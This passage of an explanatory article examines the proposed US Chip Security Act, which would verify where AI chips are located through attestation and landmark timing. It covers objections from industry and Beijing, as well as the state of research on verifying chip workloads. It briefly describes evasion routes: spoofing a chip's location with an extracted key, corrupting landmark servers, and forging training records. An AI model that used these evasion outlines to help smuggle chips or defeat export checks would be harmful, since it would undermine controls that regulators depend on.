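The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor and former physicist, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account. Two weeks later, Nvidia decided to require foreign neoclouds to use its own tool, which makes Foster's account easier to believe.

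The Senate attached the measure and two other bills on chip exports to its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, became the last negotiator to approve the three measures for the final package. Congress had not yet passed the package, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

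The Act would not let anyone switch off a diverted chip. Infobae reports that Foster plans a stricter bill next year that would require licences to operate advanced processors, with each chip verifying its licence before connecting. That would address the problem of chips that don't report their location, because a chip without a valid licence would be useless to a smuggler. It would also give whoever issues the licences power over data centres around the world, which is bound to concern foreign governments.

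### Objections from buyers, industry and Beijing

Some lawful owners keep their chips offline for security. A bank or a defence ministry, for example, may run an offline data centre, where landmark servers cannot check the chips' location. The CAIS Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, says the Act lets such sites use on-site audits instead. But a smuggler could claim the same exemption, so an exporter should agree with BIS before the sale which sites will be offline, and someone has to visit them.

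If an attacker extracted a chip's private key, a computer near Singapore could sign replies while the chip worked in Shenzhen. The signatures would be valid, and the response times would fit a chip near Singapore. Extracting a key from a well-designed chip should be expensive, and if each chip has its own key, the attacker has to repeat the work for every chip. A checker might also notice the theft if two devices used the same identity. These safeguards don't prove that a key hasn't leaked, so occasional visits would still be useful, even at sites with perfect replies.

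The landmarks can also be compromised. IAPS cites work in which an attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks shifted a device's apparent position by about 700 km. Under the simple distance rule, one corrupted landmark could be enough to falsify a chip's location if officials relied on it alone. To reduce this risk, they could have two separately managed landmarks time the same chip.

Privacy is a problem mainly if the tool collects more than it needs. A location check needs only a challenge, a signature and a time. Fleet Intelligence also collects data on power use and temperature, which help an operator maintain its servers but can also suggest whether a tenant is training a model. Nvidia could address much of this concern by separating the location check from the maintenance monitoring. IAPS's version is even less intrusive, because owners can use it to prove a claim about a chip's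 location but the authorities can't use it to monitor a chip on their own initiative.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a Washington policy group, opposes the Act partly because compulsory security mechanisms could create new vulnerabilities. It cites the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US government promoted in the 1990s with a built-in way for the authorities to listen to calls. A researcher at AT&T found a serious flaw in 1994, and only one commercial phone ever used the chip. The comparison is only partly fair, because Clipper gave officials a way to read private communications, whereas an attestation key only identifies a chip. But a program that runs in thousands of data centres and reports to one company is still an attractive target for hackers, even if it can't read anyone's data.

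Buyers may distrust the technology despite engineers' assurances. In DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, the industry group ITI argues that the Act would strengthen foreign doubts about American products, although it calls those doubts unfounded. The Act's supporters point out that, by its own terms, it may not be read as requiring a kill switch or a "geofencing mechanism", which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. Nvidia says its tool has no kill switch, according to Mujtaba's *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location To Tackle Trafficking*. A Malaysian operator might trust the arrangement more if Malaysia's own government ran one of the landmarks.

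China complained before most of this happened. Its officials warned Nvidia in 2025 against tracking features and possible back doors, Vietnam Star reports, and the company said its products had none. According to the Taipei Times (2025), Nvidia said there was no such thing as a "good" secret back door. The same week, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, confirmed that the administration was discussing software or physical changes to chips to track their location better.

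Beijing's objection matters little for chips that should never have reached China, but it matters more for H200s that BIS has licensed for sale there, since Beijing can tell Chinese companies not to buy them. Timed replies would also be much less useful for those sales. A landmark server close enough to confirm that a chip is in Shanghai would probably have to be in China, where the authorities could take control of it. Even an uncompromised server could not show whether the chip was in Alibaba's data centre or in a military laboratory elsewhere in the city.

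### What a chip can show about its work

A server in Johor would answer the Singapore landmark just as quickly and truthfully if an engineer in Hangzhou were renting it. An exporter therefore has to treat identity, location and workload as separate questions, with evidence of very different quality for each:

| | What a successful check establishes | What it depends on | State of development, late 2026 |
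|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | This particular chip is switched on and reachable | The key staying inside the chip | In commercial use |
| Location | The chip is within some distance of a landmark | The key, an honest landmark and the speed of light | Trials, and Nvidia's tool on more than 100,000 chips |
| Workload | A certain program ran, or a training record is genuine | The method, and somebody who understands the program | Mostly research |

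Attestation can already provide limited evidence about a chip's workload. The chip's signed report can help prove that a server started with a particular, unaltered program, but the checker must know what that program does. A general tool for training neural networks can produce a system that ranks videos or one that writes software, depending on the data and instructions the tenant supplies. Confidential computing also makes outside inspection harder because it hides the tenant's work from the operator.

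In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed a fuller proof of training, in which chips store occasional snapshots of a model while it trains. The developer would then give inspectors a record of the whole run, and they would repeat short sections to check that one snapshot leads to the next. This takes far less computation than repeating the whole run, but the inspectors need access to the training data, which a company might guard more closely than the model. Ordinary AI chips also give slightly different results when they repeat the same calculation, so inspectors have to accept an approximate match. Other researchers have shown that a cheat can exploit that tolerance to forge some kinds of training record.

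Cryptographic proofs could let a developer show that it had done a calculation correctly without revealing the data. The developer would produce a short mathematical proof, which a checker could verify in moments. Producing the proof still takes vastly more computation than the calculation itself. In published experiments, proving a single training step for a network of about ten million parameters took many minutes. By comparison, DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters and was trained over a very large number of steps.

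The most immediate use for BIS would be for the recommendation-system exemption in the November 2026 rule, where the licence requirement depends on what the chips are doing. ITI says a version of the Chip Security Act raised the possibility of requiring "workload verification methods", and objects that companies might have to report their customers' computing tasks to the US government. No existing method could reliably show BIS that a thousand rented chips did "nothing except" rank videos.

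The main threshold in that rule depends on who has access, so even a perfect proof of workload would not show whether it had been met. The robotics firm in the hypothetical Johor example could prove which model it had trained on its 480 chips, but the proof would be the same whether the firm's owner was in Singapore or Shenzhen.
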